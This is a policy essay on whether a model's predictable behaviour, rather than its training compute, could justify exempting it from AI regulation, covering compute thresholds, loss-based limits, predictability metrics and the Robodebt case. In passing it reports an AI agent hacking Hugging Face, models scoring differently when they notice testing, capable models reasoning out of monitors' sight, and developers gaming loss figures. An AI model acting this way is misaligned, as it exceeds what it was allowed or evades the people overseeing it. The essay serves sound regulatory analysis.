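# Predictable behaviour instead of model size as a ground for exempting AI from regulation

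## How size and capability now decide which models are regulated

Since 2023, legislators in Europe and the United States have often decided which AI models to regulate by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. Developers of models above a set threshold have extra duties, such as testing for dangerous abilities and reporting to a regulator. Most of these duties do not apply to models below the threshold. Legislators use the number of operations as a proxy for capability because models trained with more of them have generally been able to do more, and because the number is easy to calculate.

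Such a count does not measure how a model behaves. A developer might therefore ask for relief from certain rules because its model is predictable, meaning that someone can forecast a stated outcome of using it, such as an error or a harm. Judging that request takes some knowledge of those rules and the reasons for them.

### Models, systems and the two meanings of size

A trained model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a pattern called an architecture. During training, a computer runs data through the model and gradually adjusts the parameters to make the model better at its task, which for a language model is usually predicting the next piece of text. Training compute is the total number of operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP).

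Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one NVIDIA A100, a common AI chip of the early 2020s, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed. A training run of 10^25 operations would therefore occupy about 53,000 of these chips for a week, and longer in practice because chips seldom reach their rated speed.

For language models a rule of thumb links compute to the other common measure of size, the parameter count:

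C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, the formula gives 6.3 × 10^24 operations, which is below the European threshold of 10^25. Doubling the data raises the total to 1.26 × 10^25, above the threshold, without changing the number of parameters. "Size" can refer to either parameter count or compute, and laws nearly always use compute.

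People also use models as part of larger systems. Heim and Koessler define the model as the parameters and source code, and the system as everything around them: the interface, the calls to other models and other software. They add that regulators have no common way of distinguishing the two. The difference matters for an exemption because the same model may be used in a tool that sorts invoices and in an agent that writes and runs its own code. A forecast of how the model behaves in the invoice tool may not hold for the agent.

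An exemption frees a model or system from duties that would otherwise apply. Someone has to show that its conditions hold, and a regulator can withdraw it when they no longer do. A lighter tier instead assigns fewer duties from the start to everyone on one side of a line, and nobody has to apply for it. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, contains both. Models under the compute line fall into a lighter tier, while models with openly published parameters under a free licence are exempt from some documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk.

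### The lines as they stood in December 2026

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. The provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against attack. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists the risks that providers of the most advanced models must address: cybersecurity, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and threats to fundamental rights.

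Every provider of a general-purpose model, including those below the line, must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content. Compute also helps determine which models fall into this lower tier. In guidelines of July 2025, the Commission treated 10^23 FLOP, together with the ability to generate text, speech, images or video, as an indication that a model is general-purpose. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties by evaluating models, restricting their access to the market and fining providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

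The 10^25 compute threshold dates from 2023. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) warned in April that tens of models would pass it within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the figure, but Bertuzzi reported that it had not committed to doing so. The Act lets the Commission amend the figure by delegated act, without new legislation, but there is no sign that it did so in the following months. The EU amended the Act itself in 2026, but the changes Xinhua described postponed rules for high-risk systems and did not include a new compute figure. The presumption at 10^25 therefore appears to stand, though anyone drafting an exemption from it should check the consolidated text first.

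In the United States the usual figure is ten times higher. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also use 10^26 to identify frontier models, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. The AI company Anthropic, which supported SB 53, has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers since June 2026.

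### Why regulators count operations

Heim and Koessler give the fullest defence of compute thresholds, but they claim only that compute can serve as an "initial filter", not that it measures danger. Regulators would use it to identify, with little effort, which models deserve a closer look. They would then use better but more laborious methods to decide which safeguards each model needs.

The case for regulating models by their training compute rests on six features of compute. It tracks risk, because models trained with more compute predict text better and tend to have more abilities, some of which are dangerous. It is easy to calculate. Developers can estimate it before training begins, and so before anyone can misuse the model. Outsiders such as cloud providers can confirm it without learning trade secrets. Reducing it to stay below a threshold generally produces a weaker model, so developers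 gain much less from evading the rule. Finally, large amounts of compute are expensive, so a compute threshold spares small firms.

Five standards follow for any criterion that would decide who carries duties, including a criterion that would release someone from them:

1. Link to harm: the criterion should rise and fall with the harm that the duties exist to prevent.
2. Time: the regulator should have the answer before the harm can occur, and preferably before release.
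3. Cost: applicants and the regulator should both be able to afford the measurement.
4. Checkability: someone other than the applicant should be able to confirm the result.
5. Resistance to gaming: an applicant should not be able to pass without having the property that the criterion is meant to detect.

The sixth feature, sparing small firms, belongs under cost. An exemption that requires a million dollars of testing would mostly help companies that can already afford to comply.

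Compute does very well on time, cost and ease of checking, but its link to harm is weaker. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that some models with high compute may pose little concern, and some with low compute may pose significant risks. They therefore argue that compute alone should generally not determine which safeguards a developer must adopt. They also allow for precautionary safeguards that start at a compute threshold, provided that a developer can drop them later if they turn out to be unnecessary. An exemption for predictable models would fit at that later stage. It would keep the compute threshold and define what evidence should exempt a model above it.

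They also foresaw problems with any fixed threshold. Better algorithms let developers reach a given ability with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold over time, but cheaper computing brings smaller companies over it, which is a reason to raise it. Both pressures were visible in October 2026, when a bill drafted by Anthropic with a threshold of 10^25 circulated in Congress. The investor David Sacks objected that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", in a post carried by 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

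### Where size and ability have come apart

In 2024 Heim and Koessler expected algorithmic progress to gradually weaken the link between compute and risk, and two years later it had weakened a great deal. On 4 December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier, and in many cases with considerably fewer. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, attributes recent growth in model capabilities mainly to better algorithms. 机器之心 reports that he thinks a developer might in future stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 operations in a single training run.

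This directly affects the state laws. Kaplan's colleague Sam McCandlish said that a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs of training compute can miss capable models if used alone, and that relying on it had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). In that incident, in July, an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

The word "most" in the disclosure allows for exceptions. In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) read the disclosure as bad news for any international agreement that relies on monitoring large computing clusters, and noted that the figure includes the later stages of training. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's very strongest models having used more than 10^26. If Nesov is right, the state threshold still covers those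 models but misses the tier just below them. A threshold of 10^25 would cover more of that tier, and McCandlish expects it to include more Claude models.

A second body of evidence concerns pretraining loss, which some researchers would like to use in place of compute. Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. Its loss is the average surprise per token on text that the developer held back from training:

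L = −(1/n) × Σ log p(token i, given the tokens before it)

A model that gives every correct token a high probability has a loss near zero. Perplexity expresses the same quantity as e^L, where L is the loss. A loss of 0.9 gives a perplexity of about 2.5, which means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.5 equally likely tokens.

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed basing safety limits on perplexity (*Perplexity and Intelligence*, 2026). Developers would agree on common limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", and would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a stated milestone. To start the process, he published the prediction losses of OpenAI's models back to GPT-3.5. He expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of roughly 0.68 to 0.7 on OpenAI's scale,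 but writes that he does not know what they will be. GPT-6.2 Astra stood at 0.761 and an unreleased OpenAI model from November at 0.732.

The proposal is attractive because loss sums up broad ability in one figure and does not hit a ceiling the way test scores do. Developers can measure it before the later training stages begin. Loss also reflects changes that compute does not. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the evaluation organisation METR, found that OpenAI's loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025.

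In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) responded with Anthropic's loss figures, but objected that a model's abilities can rise enormously after pretraining while its pretraining loss stays the same. Developers produce these gains through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. The capability scores below come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

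| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The two companies measure loss on different data and in different units, so their figures can be compared only within each company. Among OpenAI's models, a loss limit set between 0.876 and 0.902 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable of the two. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's summary that loss tends to set a minimum for a model's capabilities but no maximum. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, interprets OpenAI's figures the same way, arguing that pretraining changed little in the almost three years between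 GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all the progress came from later stages.

These figures are the clearest evidence against measuring size by pretraining compute alone. They are weaker evidence against measuring total compute, because reinforcement learning also uses compute and o3 may have taken many more operations in total than GPT-4o. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining compute because later stages typically used about 1% as much. The AI Act's recitals instead include all the compute used to improve a model before release, an approach that has held up better.

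Loss is also easy to distort, and it is hard to compare across companies even when they act in good faith, because each splits text into tokens differently. Suppose two models have the same total loss of 100 on a passage. If one company splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 140, the first reports a loss of 1.0 per token and the second 0.71. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive comparison would put Anthropic's models closer to any fixed limit.

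Developers can easily distort a model's measured loss on purpose. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a model that never produces the letter Z. Because the model gives every token containing a Z a probability of zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, its measured loss is infinite, however capable it is at everything else. Auditors would catch that trick, but subtler ones, such as switching to a training objective other than next-token prediction, might not clearly count as cheating. Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal as a start, provided that a competent third party judges compliance and that developers amend the standard as they learn.

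Kaplan's explanation of why pretraining loss is so easy to game also applies to other criteria. Customers do not pay for a low loss, so a developer can make the number look worse with almost no harm to its business. To get a worse score on a broad capability index, the developer would have to ship a worse product or lie, and auditors would be more likely to catch the lie. Regulators should therefore prefer criteria that developers cannot game without hurting their product or risking getting caught. Predictability only partly meets this standard, because customers value reliable answers on everyday tasks but seldom see how a model behaves in rare and dangerous ones.

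There is also a little direct evidence on how size relates to behaviour. Anthropic ran an automated audit of four models of the same generation, scoring them for misaligned behaviour, or conduct at odds with what their developers intend. Lower scores are better, and they fell as the underlying pretrained model became larger and more capable, from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. A rule that assumed larger models behave worse would have ranked these four in reverse order. The evidence is weak because it covers only four models from one company, scored by that company's own audit, and Kaplan calls the result preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to notice that it was being tested, so part of its good score may reflect better behaviour under test.

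A larger model might be harder to monitor even if it behaves better on average. OpenAI reported that as a model's loss falls, it can do a wider range of tasks without writing out its reasoning, which leaves human monitors less to read.

### Other ways of drawing the line

The best-developed alternative to a size threshold is a capability threshold, which is based on what a model can do in tests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how AI companies use these thresholds. A developer names in advance an ability that would create intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical training to make a biological or chemical weapon. The developer then tests the model for that ability. In one kind of test, novices attempt a simulation of the core steps of an attack, some with the model and some without, to measure how much the model raises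 their success rate.

Capability is far more closely connected to harm than a count of operations is, and in a sense European law already regulates on that basis. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025) explains that the Act regulates general-purpose models "according to their capabilities". The Act uses the compute figure to presume capability, so that the Commission does not have to test every model.

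Regulating models by capability depends on tests that are hard to get right. Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, warned in a call for proposals that capability evaluations were "not on track for the role they are expected to play". In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. Testing also takes skilled people, and the EU unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A model can be tested only once it has been trained. Kaplan proposes placing outside evaluators within the companies, with employee-like access, so that they can examine models before release. Heim and Koessler accept that capability is a better proxy for risk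 than compute, but would still reserve it for the second stage because a first filter has to work early and cheaply.

Some legislators want to ban AI systems that have certain traits. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill, which has not become law, would ban superintelligent AI and any system with a listed "precursor" trait, and would pause advanced AI development. Supporters of a trait list can soundly argue that if certain properties make a system dangerous, the law can name them and ignore how the developer produced them, so more efficient algorithms would not let developers avoid the rules. But the list's wording determines which systems are banned. In November, the magazine Reason objected in *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* that the bill would cover systems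 already in use.

Regulation can also apply to the developer instead of the model. In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed applying frontier rules to large AI companies, with a trigger such as annual spending on AI research. Such a rule covers models that a company uses internally and has never released, and a company cannot avoid it for a single model by changing the training method. SB 53 partly follows this approach, since it reserves its heaviest duties for frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. However, a company-based rule also covers a large company's harmless models and may miss a small company's dangerous one. An exemption for individual models would also fit poorly into a scheme whose duties concern how a whole company manages risk.

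The oldest approach regulates uses and harms, whatever the technology, and much of the AI Act follows it. The Act bans certain practices, such as manipulating people or exploiting their vulnerabilities, and sets rules for "high-risk" systems according to where people use them. The EU has postponed some of the high-risk rules to December 2027, and those for systems built into regulated products to August 2028. None of these provisions depends on training compute, so a model exempted from the systemic-risk duties would still be subject to them wherever they apply.

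Exemptions that cover only a narrow task fit naturally into use-based rules. These rules are less helpful for a general-purpose model, because nobody can list all its later uses when it is released.

Rules can also select models by the harm they might cause. Anthropic's draft bill would let the US government block a model only if it poses a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026). This ties regulation directly to harm, but a government that must show an imminent catastrophe before it acts will often lack the evidence until late. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that the draft was much weaker than a rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, and might make it legally harder to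 stop a dangerous release than it is today. The word "foreseeable" does bring prediction into the law, but it requires the government to show that harm is foreseeable before intervening, whereas an exemption for predictable behaviour would require the developer to show that its model is predictable in order to avoid regulation.

### The gap a predictability exemption would fill

No law or bill known by December 2026 exempts a model because someone has measured its behaviour and found it predictable. The closest provision is Article 52 of the AI Act. A provider whose model passes the compute threshold may submit, with its notification, substantiated arguments that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The Commission can accept or reject these arguments. The article does not mention predictability or set a test for it.

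A provider could still argue for an exemption on the ground that its model behaves predictably, but that argument is weak on some of the five standards. Nobody can do more than roughly forecast a model's behaviour before the model exists, so predictability cannot replace compute as the early filter. It would have to be used at the second stage, alongside capability tests, and would share many of their problems with cost and gaming. Predictability is also a less reliable guide to harm than it looks. An engineer may be able to forecast very accurately that a model will give working instructions for a poison to anyone who asks, but that is no reason to exempt it. The provider has to name the outcome it claims to predict, and the regulator has to decide whether the duties exist to prevent that outcome.

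## Deciding what has to be predictable

A regulator can check the claim "this model is predictable" only if the applicant names the outcome and states who makes the forecast, what information the forecaster has, and how far ahead the forecast extends.

*Predictable artificial intelligence* (Zhou, Casares and colleagues, Artificial Intelligence, January 2026) uses the example of a language model that reads consumer complaints and sends each to one of five departments. A checkable claim might be that a separate statistical model, given only the text of a complaint, will forecast before the complaint is routed whether the language model will pick the wrong department. If that claim is true, changing any part of it can make it false.

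### The four choices

The outcome to be predicted could be the exact output, an error or a harm. Predicting the exact output is hardest and seldom useful, because anyone who could predict a chatbot's answer would not need the chatbot. Zhou and colleagues make a similar point about self-driving cars. Nobody can predict every manoeuvre, because many depend on other drivers, but passengers only need to know whether they will arrive safely.

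An applicant who wants relief from the systemic-risk duties has to forecast harms as well as errors, because the two are different. Sending a complaint to the wrong department is an error, but it may do little damage. An answer that helps someone break into a hospital's computers is harmful even if it is correct.

The forecaster could be a person, the system itself (through the confidence it attaches to its answers) or a separate predictor trained on past test results. These differ a lot in skill, so the applicant has to name one.

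The forecaster's information includes facts about the users as well as the task. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, points out that two people can run the same program and see different failure rates, because one often enters the inputs that trigger a fault. Zhao therefore wants every reliability claim to state its "operational profile", meaning which requests and conditions occur in use and how often.

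The last choice is when to make the forecast. A content filter makes its forecast after the model has written an answer but before the user sees it. This is easier than forecasting from the request alone, but it may come too late for an agent that has already sent an email or moved money. At the other extreme, developers forecast the test scores of models they have not yet trained. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the preprint of the journal article, includes this time horizon in its main formula. The published version moves it to an appendix and starts from a simpler case, with one system, one user and one task at a time.

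### The formal definition

Zhou and colleagues call the AI under study the base system. The validity indicator, V, is whatever measurable outcome matters, such as 1 if a complaint reaches the right department and 0 if it does not. The predictor takes a case i, a system s and a user u, and returns a probability for each value of V. It does not attempt the base system's own task. Unpredictability, written Q, is the smallest average penalty that any permitted predictor can achieve:

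Q = min over p̂ in F_b of E[ S( p̂(V | i, s, u), v ) ]

Here v is the actual outcome, S is the penalty for a poor forecast, and E is the average over the cases, systems and users in question. F_b is the family of predictors that someone could build within a budget b, which may limit data, computing power or the number of features.

A model has a single figure for training compute but not for predictability, which depends on the family of predictors, F_b. The same model can be hard to forecast with a predictor that uses one feature and easy with one that uses two. If a rule does not specify the family of predictors and the range of cases, applicants can choose those that make their models look most predictable.

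### Six cars with the same average

Zhou and colleagues illustrate the definition with six imaginary self-driving cars, A to F. All six have the same average validity, 62.5%, so a regulator who looked only at average performance could not tell them apart. Car A's results depend on how winding the road is, car B's on how foggy it is, and those of cars C and D on both. No simple formula based on those two features could predict the results of cars E and F. The owner of car A can use it only on straight roads, but the owner of car E has no similar way to decide when to use it.

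The Brier score puts a number on the difference. It is the mean squared gap between the forecast f, a probability between 0 and 1, and the outcome o, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure:

B = (1/N) × Σ (f − o)²

Lower scores are better. Suppose that car A succeeds on every easy journey, which make up 62.5% of the total, and fails on every hard one. A forecaster who can tell easy journeys from hard ones gives 1 for the easy and 0 for the hard, and scores 0. Now suppose that another car also succeeds 62.5% of the time, but fails at random. The best available forecast is 0.625 for every journey, which gives:

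0.625 × (0.625 − 1)² + 0.375 × (0.625 − 0)² = 0.625 × 0.375 ≈ 0.234

No forecaster can expect to beat that. In general, if the true probability of success is p, the expected score for a forecast f is p(1 − p) + (f − p)². The first term comes from chance in the system and its surroundings, and the second from the forecaster's error. The second term is zero when f equals p, so a forecaster does best by reporting the probability honestly. Someone who predicted success with certainty on every journey would score 0.375.

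The forecaster's information matters just as much. Car A behaves the same whether or not the forecaster knows how winding the road is, but someone who doesn't know can also do no better than a forecast of 0.625, which scores 0.234.

The raw score is misleading for rare harms. If a system causes harm once in 1,000 uses, a forecaster who answers "0.1%" every time scores about 0.001, close to the perfect score of 0, but cannot tell a dangerous use from a safe one. A drafter can correct for this by requiring an improvement over that constant forecast, measured as 1 − B / (p(1 − p)), where B is the raw score and p is the rate of harm. This measure is 0 for the constant forecast and 1 for a perfect one.

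### Why predictability needs a minimum level of performance

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a system that always fails is perfectly predictable, so they look for a balance between low unpredictability and high validity. One of their tools is the validity envelope, the largest set of conditions in which average validity is at least ω and the forecasting penalty is at most σ. With ω at 0.99 and σ at 0.01, car A's envelope contains all the easy journeys. The envelope of the car that fails at random is empty, because no set of conditions chosen in advance raises its success rate above 62.5%. A regulator could define an exemption in almost the same way and set both numbers.

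Zhou and colleagues go further and argue that developers should put predictability ahead of performance. Their example is a contest between software agents in simulated navigation tasks, in which an agent called Sparklemotion was more accurate than one called Juohmaru but much less predictable. They suggest that Juohmaru might be the better choice. That depends on how much harm an unexpected failure does compared with the value of an extra success, which a regulator seldom knows for every use. Setting minimums for both performance and predictability avoids the need to trade them off.

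### Accuracy, determinism and explanation

A system can be predictable without being accurate. A complaint router that is always wrong is as easy to forecast as one that is always right. Zhou and colleagues give a router that picks departments at random a predictability of 0.20, but this conflicts with their own definition, the share of cases in which the best predictor correctly forecasts success or failure. Such a router is wrong 80% of the time, so someone who always forecast "wrong" would be right 80% of the time, and the figure should be 0.80. A forecaster can therefore look skilled without being able to tell one complaint from another.

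Determinism does not guarantee predictability. A deterministic program always gives the same output for the same input and state, but Zhao explains that its failures can still surprise an assessor, who does not know which inputs trigger faults or which inputs users will send. Zhao cites a study of nine large IBM software products in which about a third of the observed faults were of a kind that caused a failure only about once every 5,000 years on average. An applicant who removes the randomness from a language model's answers therefore makes its behaviour repeatable, which helps with testing, but does not show that anyone can predict its errors.

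A system can also be easy to explain even though its errors are hard to forecast. A router that sends every complaint to the same department is very simple, but to forecast which complaints it will misroute, a predictor has to work out where each one belongs, which is the problem the router was supposed to solve. Explanations also usually come after a failure, whereas a decision to exempt a system requires a forecast beforehand.

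### How well predictors do

Ordinary users forecast AI errors badly. Zhou and colleagues report experiments by Dreyfuss and Raux, who asked people to estimate whether an AI would succeed at various tasks and also ran a test with a parenting chatbot. The participants' average Brier score, where lower is better, was about 0.25, against 0.15 for a predictor whose stated probabilities match actual frequencies. Someone who answered "50%" to every question would also have scored 0.25. People judged the AI as they would judge a person, so they distrusted it after one mistake on a question they found easy and trusted it too much after one success on a hard question. An exemption should not assume that users will know when to be careful.

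Language models' estimates of their own success have done better, at least in older tests. Researchers had four versions of GPT-3 reformat messy data and compared the models' confidence with the forecasts of a small external predictor. The largest version was correct about 69% of the time, so a constant forecast would have scored about 0.21, where lower is better. The external predictor scored 0.125, and the model's own confidence scored 0.096.

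Self-estimates have drawbacks for regulation, though. Someone has to run the model to get them, and a developer who trains a model to look well calibrated may make it perform worse. A warning would be most useful when a model states a falsehood confidently or receives an input unlike its training data, but *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?* (2025) says that simple measures based on a model's word probabilities work poorly in both cases.

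An external predictor can also block requests before they reach the model. In the GPT-3 study, refusing every request with a forecast success rate below 1% avoided 46% of the failures and lost only 1.5% of the correct answers. This raised the share of correct answers from 55.2% to 69.2%, but nearly a third of the answers that got through were still wrong.

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) ran the most thorough test of external predictors in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. They wrote 18 scales for the demands of a question, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of the natural sciences and how unusual the question is. GPT-4o then rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on these scales. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. For example, a model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales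 will probably fail a question that demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, because it falls short on the second scale.

To make the forecasts, the researchers trained a separate predictor for each of 15 language models, using the ratings and the model's past results. They measured how well each predictor separated successes from failures using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. They also measured calibration error, the average gap between forecast and actual success rates. When averaging results across language models, they gave more weight to the more accurate ones.

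| Questions | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.01 |
| From tasks absent from the predictor's training | 0.81 | 0.02 |
| From benchmarks absent from the predictor's training | 0.75 | 0.04 |

A language model fine-tuned on the text of the questions, which takes much more computing power, predicted equally well on familiar tasks but fell to 0.79 on new ones. The demand scales therefore capture something general, but a score of 0.75 means that in a quarter of comparisons between a success and a failure, the predictor rates the failure as more likely to succeed. The drop on new benchmarks was mainly in reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, and by late 2026 the leading models were of this kind. The researchers attribute the drop partly to a shortage of questions hard enough to defeat the best models. All 15 models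 date from early 2025 or before, so the figures may not hold for current ones.

Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the same research, gives a more impressive accuracy of about 88% for GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.1-405B. The 2025 preprint reports AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.87 for these two models on familiar tasks, so the 88% may be an AUROC rather than the share of forecasts that came true. An applicant who quotes such a number should have to say which measure it is.

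These results concern whether a model answers correctly. In the supplement to the Nature version of *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (2026), the researchers describe their work as purely about capabilities and leave safety for future work. In a post titled *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, one of the co-authors looks forward to extending the scales to propensities, meaning what a model tends to do. An applicant could use demand scales today to argue that a tutoring program's mistakes are foreseeable, but not to support a claim about how often a model will deceive its users or assist an attack.

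### Robodebt and predictable harm

The strongest objection to the exemption is that a system can be predictably harmful, as Australia's Robodebt scheme was without using any machine learning. The Department of Human Services designed the scheme to recover overpaid welfare benefits. Between 2015 and 2019, it led the department to wrongly accuse hundreds of thousands of people of owing the government money.

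The scheme compared people's benefit records with their annual income from tax records. If the two did not match and the person did not explain the difference, it divided the income evenly over the fortnights in the period. But benefits depended on what people earned in each fortnight. Suppose that a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then stops work to study and correctly claims a student benefit for the other half. Her income for the year is $26,000. Averaging assigns her $1,000 in all 26 fortnights, including the 13 in which she earned nothing, and so turns her benefits into a debt. A student quoted in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* described a nearly identical case.

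Robodebt was highly predictable by most of the standards above. Anyone with the records could calculate the exact output. The errors were also foreseeable, because averaging misstates fortnightly income whenever earnings are uneven. According to The Conversation, official figures showed that about 53% of casual workers had pay that varied between pay periods in 2014, and such figures had been broadly stable since 2008. Peter Whiteford, a professor of social policy, warned about the averaging in 2017. He recalled in ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts* thinking at the time that "they can't possibly have done that".

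By the end of 2016 the scheme was under heavy public criticism, and in April 2017 The Register's *Ombudsman slams Centrelink debt recovery system* (2017) reported an official rebuke. According to the summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the government still went on raising debts from averaged income alone until November 2019. Catherine Holmes, who led that inquiry, called averaging a "patently unreliable methodology" in a preface reproduced in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

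*Accountability and justice*, a Senate committee report, puts the illegitimate debts at $1.73 billion, raised against about 433,000 people, an average of about $4,000 each. Some people went without food, and some died by suicide. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a Federal Court judge approved $475 million in compensation for about 125,000 claimants. It puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion.

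A compute threshold would not have covered Robodebt either, since nobody trained a model. But Robodebt is a stronger objection to exempting predictable systems, because the rule's predictability increased the damage. A fixed rule makes the same mistake for everyone in the same position, so a moderate harm to each person added up to a very large one across the population.

Defenders of predictability can reply that foreseeable harm is at least easier to prevent and to assign liability for. Zhou, Casares and colleagues note that liability for damage caused by AI arises when a different decision could have avoided or reduced a foreseeable risk. They would count a risk as foreseeable if "any available and conceivable diligent method" could have predicted it, so a developer could not defend itself by saying that its own staff had not noticed the risk.

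Robodebt partly supports this reply. Officials could have prevented many of the errors by obtaining evidence of fortnightly earnings before raising a debt. Because one rule had produced the errors, the government could cancel the whole class of averaged debts in 2020, and the victims could sue together. If the errors had been random, officials would have had to recheck every case. But a forecast prevents harm only if someone has both the power and a duty to act on it. Outsiders foresaw the errors, yet the scheme continued for about three years, and compensation took much longer.

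### The severity condition

An exemption therefore needs a limit on harm as well as a test of predictability. Zhao observes that failures differ in severity and that a claim must state which ones it covers. Safety engineers already calculate a probability of dangerous failure on demand: they add up how often each request occurs in use, counting only the requests on which the system fails dangerously. A regulator could adapt this by requiring the applicant to estimate:

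expected harm = N × Σ P(x) × P(failure | x) × severity(x)

where N is the number of uses in a year, P(x) is the share of uses that involve request x, and "failure" includes correct answers that do harm. N belongs in the formula because of cases like Robodebt, in which each debt was modest but the total was not.

An acceptable average doesn't rule out a rare disaster, so the condition also needs a limit on the worst credible single failure. A reasonable limit would allow only harm that the operator can reverse or fully compensate, and would exclude death, serious injury and the loss of income that someone needs to live on. The applicant should also have to block the cases that its predictor marks as risky or pass them to a person.

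The complaint router could meet these conditions for most of its work, since misrouting a complaint about a late parcel delays the customer by a few days. But misrouting a report of a gas leak could lead to a death, even if someone had accurately forecast the mistake, so the applicant would have to send such reports straight to a person or give up the exemption. For a general-purpose model, the ceiling will usually be harder to meet than the predictability test, because the applicant would have to bound the worst failure across uses that nobody has listed.

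## Checking whether small models can be presumed predictable

It takes a lot of work to show that a system's failures are foreseeable and that the worst of them is tolerable. A drafter could spare some applicants that work by presuming that any model below a certain size is predictable. The presumption would hold until someone produced evidence against it, so the regulator would have to show that a particular small model was unpredictable. A drafter could also give size a smaller role, counting it in the applicant's favour only when the other evidence is evenly balanced.

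A presumption is justified only if small models seldom behave in ways that nobody forecast. A tie-breaker needs less support, since small models would only have to surprise people somewhat less often than large ones do. In both cases the evidence has to cover unexpected abilities, harmful behaviour that the developer did not intend, and backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger.

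Most of the models in the experiments below are very small by the law's standards. Training a model with 13 billion parameters on 20 tokens per parameter takes about 6 × (1.3 × 10^10) × (2.6 × 10^11) ≈ 2 × 10^22 operations, which is one five-hundredth of the European threshold.

### Networks small enough to check completely

The presumption is true of some very simple networks. Suppose a network switches a pump on or off according to 20 sensors, each of which reads 0 or 1. It has 2^20 (1,048,576) possible inputs, and an engineer can run the network on each and record the results in a table. As long as nobody changes the parameters and the network has no random element, the table gives its output in every case.

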